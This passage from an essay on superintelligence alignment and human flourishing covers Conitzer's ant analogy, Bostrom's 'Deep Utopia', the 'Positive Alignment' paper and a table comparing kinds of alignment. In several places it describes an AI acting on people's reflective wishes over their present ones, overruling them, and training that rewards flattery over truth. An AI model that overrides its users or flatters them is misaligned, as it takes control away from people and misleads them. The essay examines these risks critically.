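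The last memoir resembles full alignment, which Conitzer thinks may not make sense. An ant that understood space travel would no longer be much like an ant, so we could learn little from its opinion about what ants want. If the council simply maximised the ants' pleasure, it would be following its own theory of what is good for them. Conitzer suggests that aligning a superintelligence really well might require solving every problem in philosophy.

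The comparison assumes that a superintelligence would be as far beyond us as we are beyond ants. Conitzer acknowledges this and says that many alignment researchers may have a more modest machine in mind. Unlike ants, humans also have language and can learn things their ancestors could not have imagined. Mathematicians, for example, simplified an AI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis within days. If people can follow the important choices after a good explanation, they can correct a machine that has misunderstood them. Otherwise they will have to trust it, and Conitzer thinks they would have more reason to if there are moral truths for it to discover.

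### Something left to do

The ants in the sixth memoir are safe and may be content, but they have no part in anything important. People would disagree about whether a human version of that life counts as flourishing. According to Forethought, Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* discusses how life could be meaningful once survival, work and progress no longer require us.

Some purposes disappear when a machine can achieve the same result. A doctor who studies medicine only to save lives has no reason to continue if a machine would save more. Other purposes depend on who does the activity. People still run marathons although cars are faster, and a father who wants to teach his daughter to swim doesn't want a better teacher to do it for him. In an interview with Clearer Thinking, Bostrom discussed how much it matters to us that the people or machines we talk to are conscious. If it matters a lot, and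 the machines are not conscious, humans will still need each other's company however clever the machines become.

A fully aligned superintelligence would take all this into account. If people on reflection wanted to make their own discoveries, it could leave some for them, much as Soares imagines it handing many decisions back. But they would know they could just ask for the answer, so their work wouldn't be necessary, and some people need it to be. This is a real loss, and a world of slower tools would avoid much of it. That loss has to be weighed against curing diseases that doctors would otherwise take centuries to understand, and most patients would probably choose the cure.

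Agency is harder to replace than work. People who found other ways to fill their days could still mind very much that they no longer decided how their society was run. An intent-aligned superintelligence would leave decisions to its operators, who may be very few. A fully aligned one would give weight to everyone's wishes, but it might act on what people would want after reflection rather than what they want now, and they would feel overruled.

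### Designing AI to support flourishing

*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) tries to address this tension in the design of AI systems. The team includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities. The paper argues that alignment research has concentrated on preventing harm, much as psychology once concentrated on mental illness, and so has given AI "a floor without a ceiling". An assistant can refuse to help build a bomb, follow every other rule, and still leave its users lonelier and worse informed.

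Ordinary training can cause this, because it rewards answers that people prefer. People may prefer flattery over the truth, or a quick answer over understanding the problem. Rules against harm also contain unstated value judgements. For example, an assistant might refuse to help with a bomb but agree to make a factory farm more efficient.

Laukkonen and colleagues want AI to actively support flourishing while users and communities decide what flourishing means. They compare a good assistant to a doctor or lawyer, who knows more than the client and gives frank advice but leaves the choice to them. A user who wanted to learn to write well could authorise an assistant to give hints and withhold finished essays. The assistant would succeed if the user completed the essay and needed less help with the next one. Laukkonen and colleagues admit that current tests mostly assess single answers, and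 they call for studies that follow people over time to see whether AI builds their skills or makes them dependent.

They say that, unlike coherent extrapolated volition, their proposal is meant to be useful now and throughout the development of AI, and doesn't assume that everyone's idea of flourishing would eventually converge. They also regard intent alignment as a necessary building block, since people who can't get an AI to do what they ask are unlikely to get it to help them flourish.

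The proposal is a sensible answer to the problem of unreflective users. But if users must choose to have an assistant that challenges them, those who most enjoy flattery may never do so, and a company that sells flattery may attract more customers. If the assistant challenges them without being asked, it is paternalistic, which Laukkonen and colleagues want to avoid. They propose many overlapping centres of oversight so that no company or government sets the values for everyone. That would help limit concentrated power, but it requires political arrangements that no training method can supply.

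### Which bar each kind of alignment could reach

The table gives a rough judgement for each kind of alignment, assuming that the alignment itself works.

| Kind of alignment | Ordinary flourishing | Common-sense utopia | Near-best future | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent alignment | Likely if many people share control, doubtful if a few do | Possible | Unlikely without a lot of moral agreement or trade | Limits on power, agreements that rivals can enforce, and protection for animals and digital minds |
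| Intent alignment with support for flourishing | More likely, because users get better advice | Possible | Still unlikely | The same protections, and evidence that people do better over many years |
| Full alignment | Almost certain | Very likely | Likely if people's reflective wishes converge on what is best, otherwise uncertain | A fair way to decide whose wishes count and to divide resources when people still disagree |

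A superintelligence could bring about ordinary flourishing without answering any deep moral question. If it reliably did what a reasonably decent and accountable government wanted, it could cure diseases and end poverty. A common-sense utopia also requires that animals and digital minds suffer very little, so it depends on people caring about beings that can't bargain for themselves.

An intent-aligned superintelligence could also help its operators build a fully aligned one. But they would have to ask it to, and by doing so they would give up a machine that does whatever they want.
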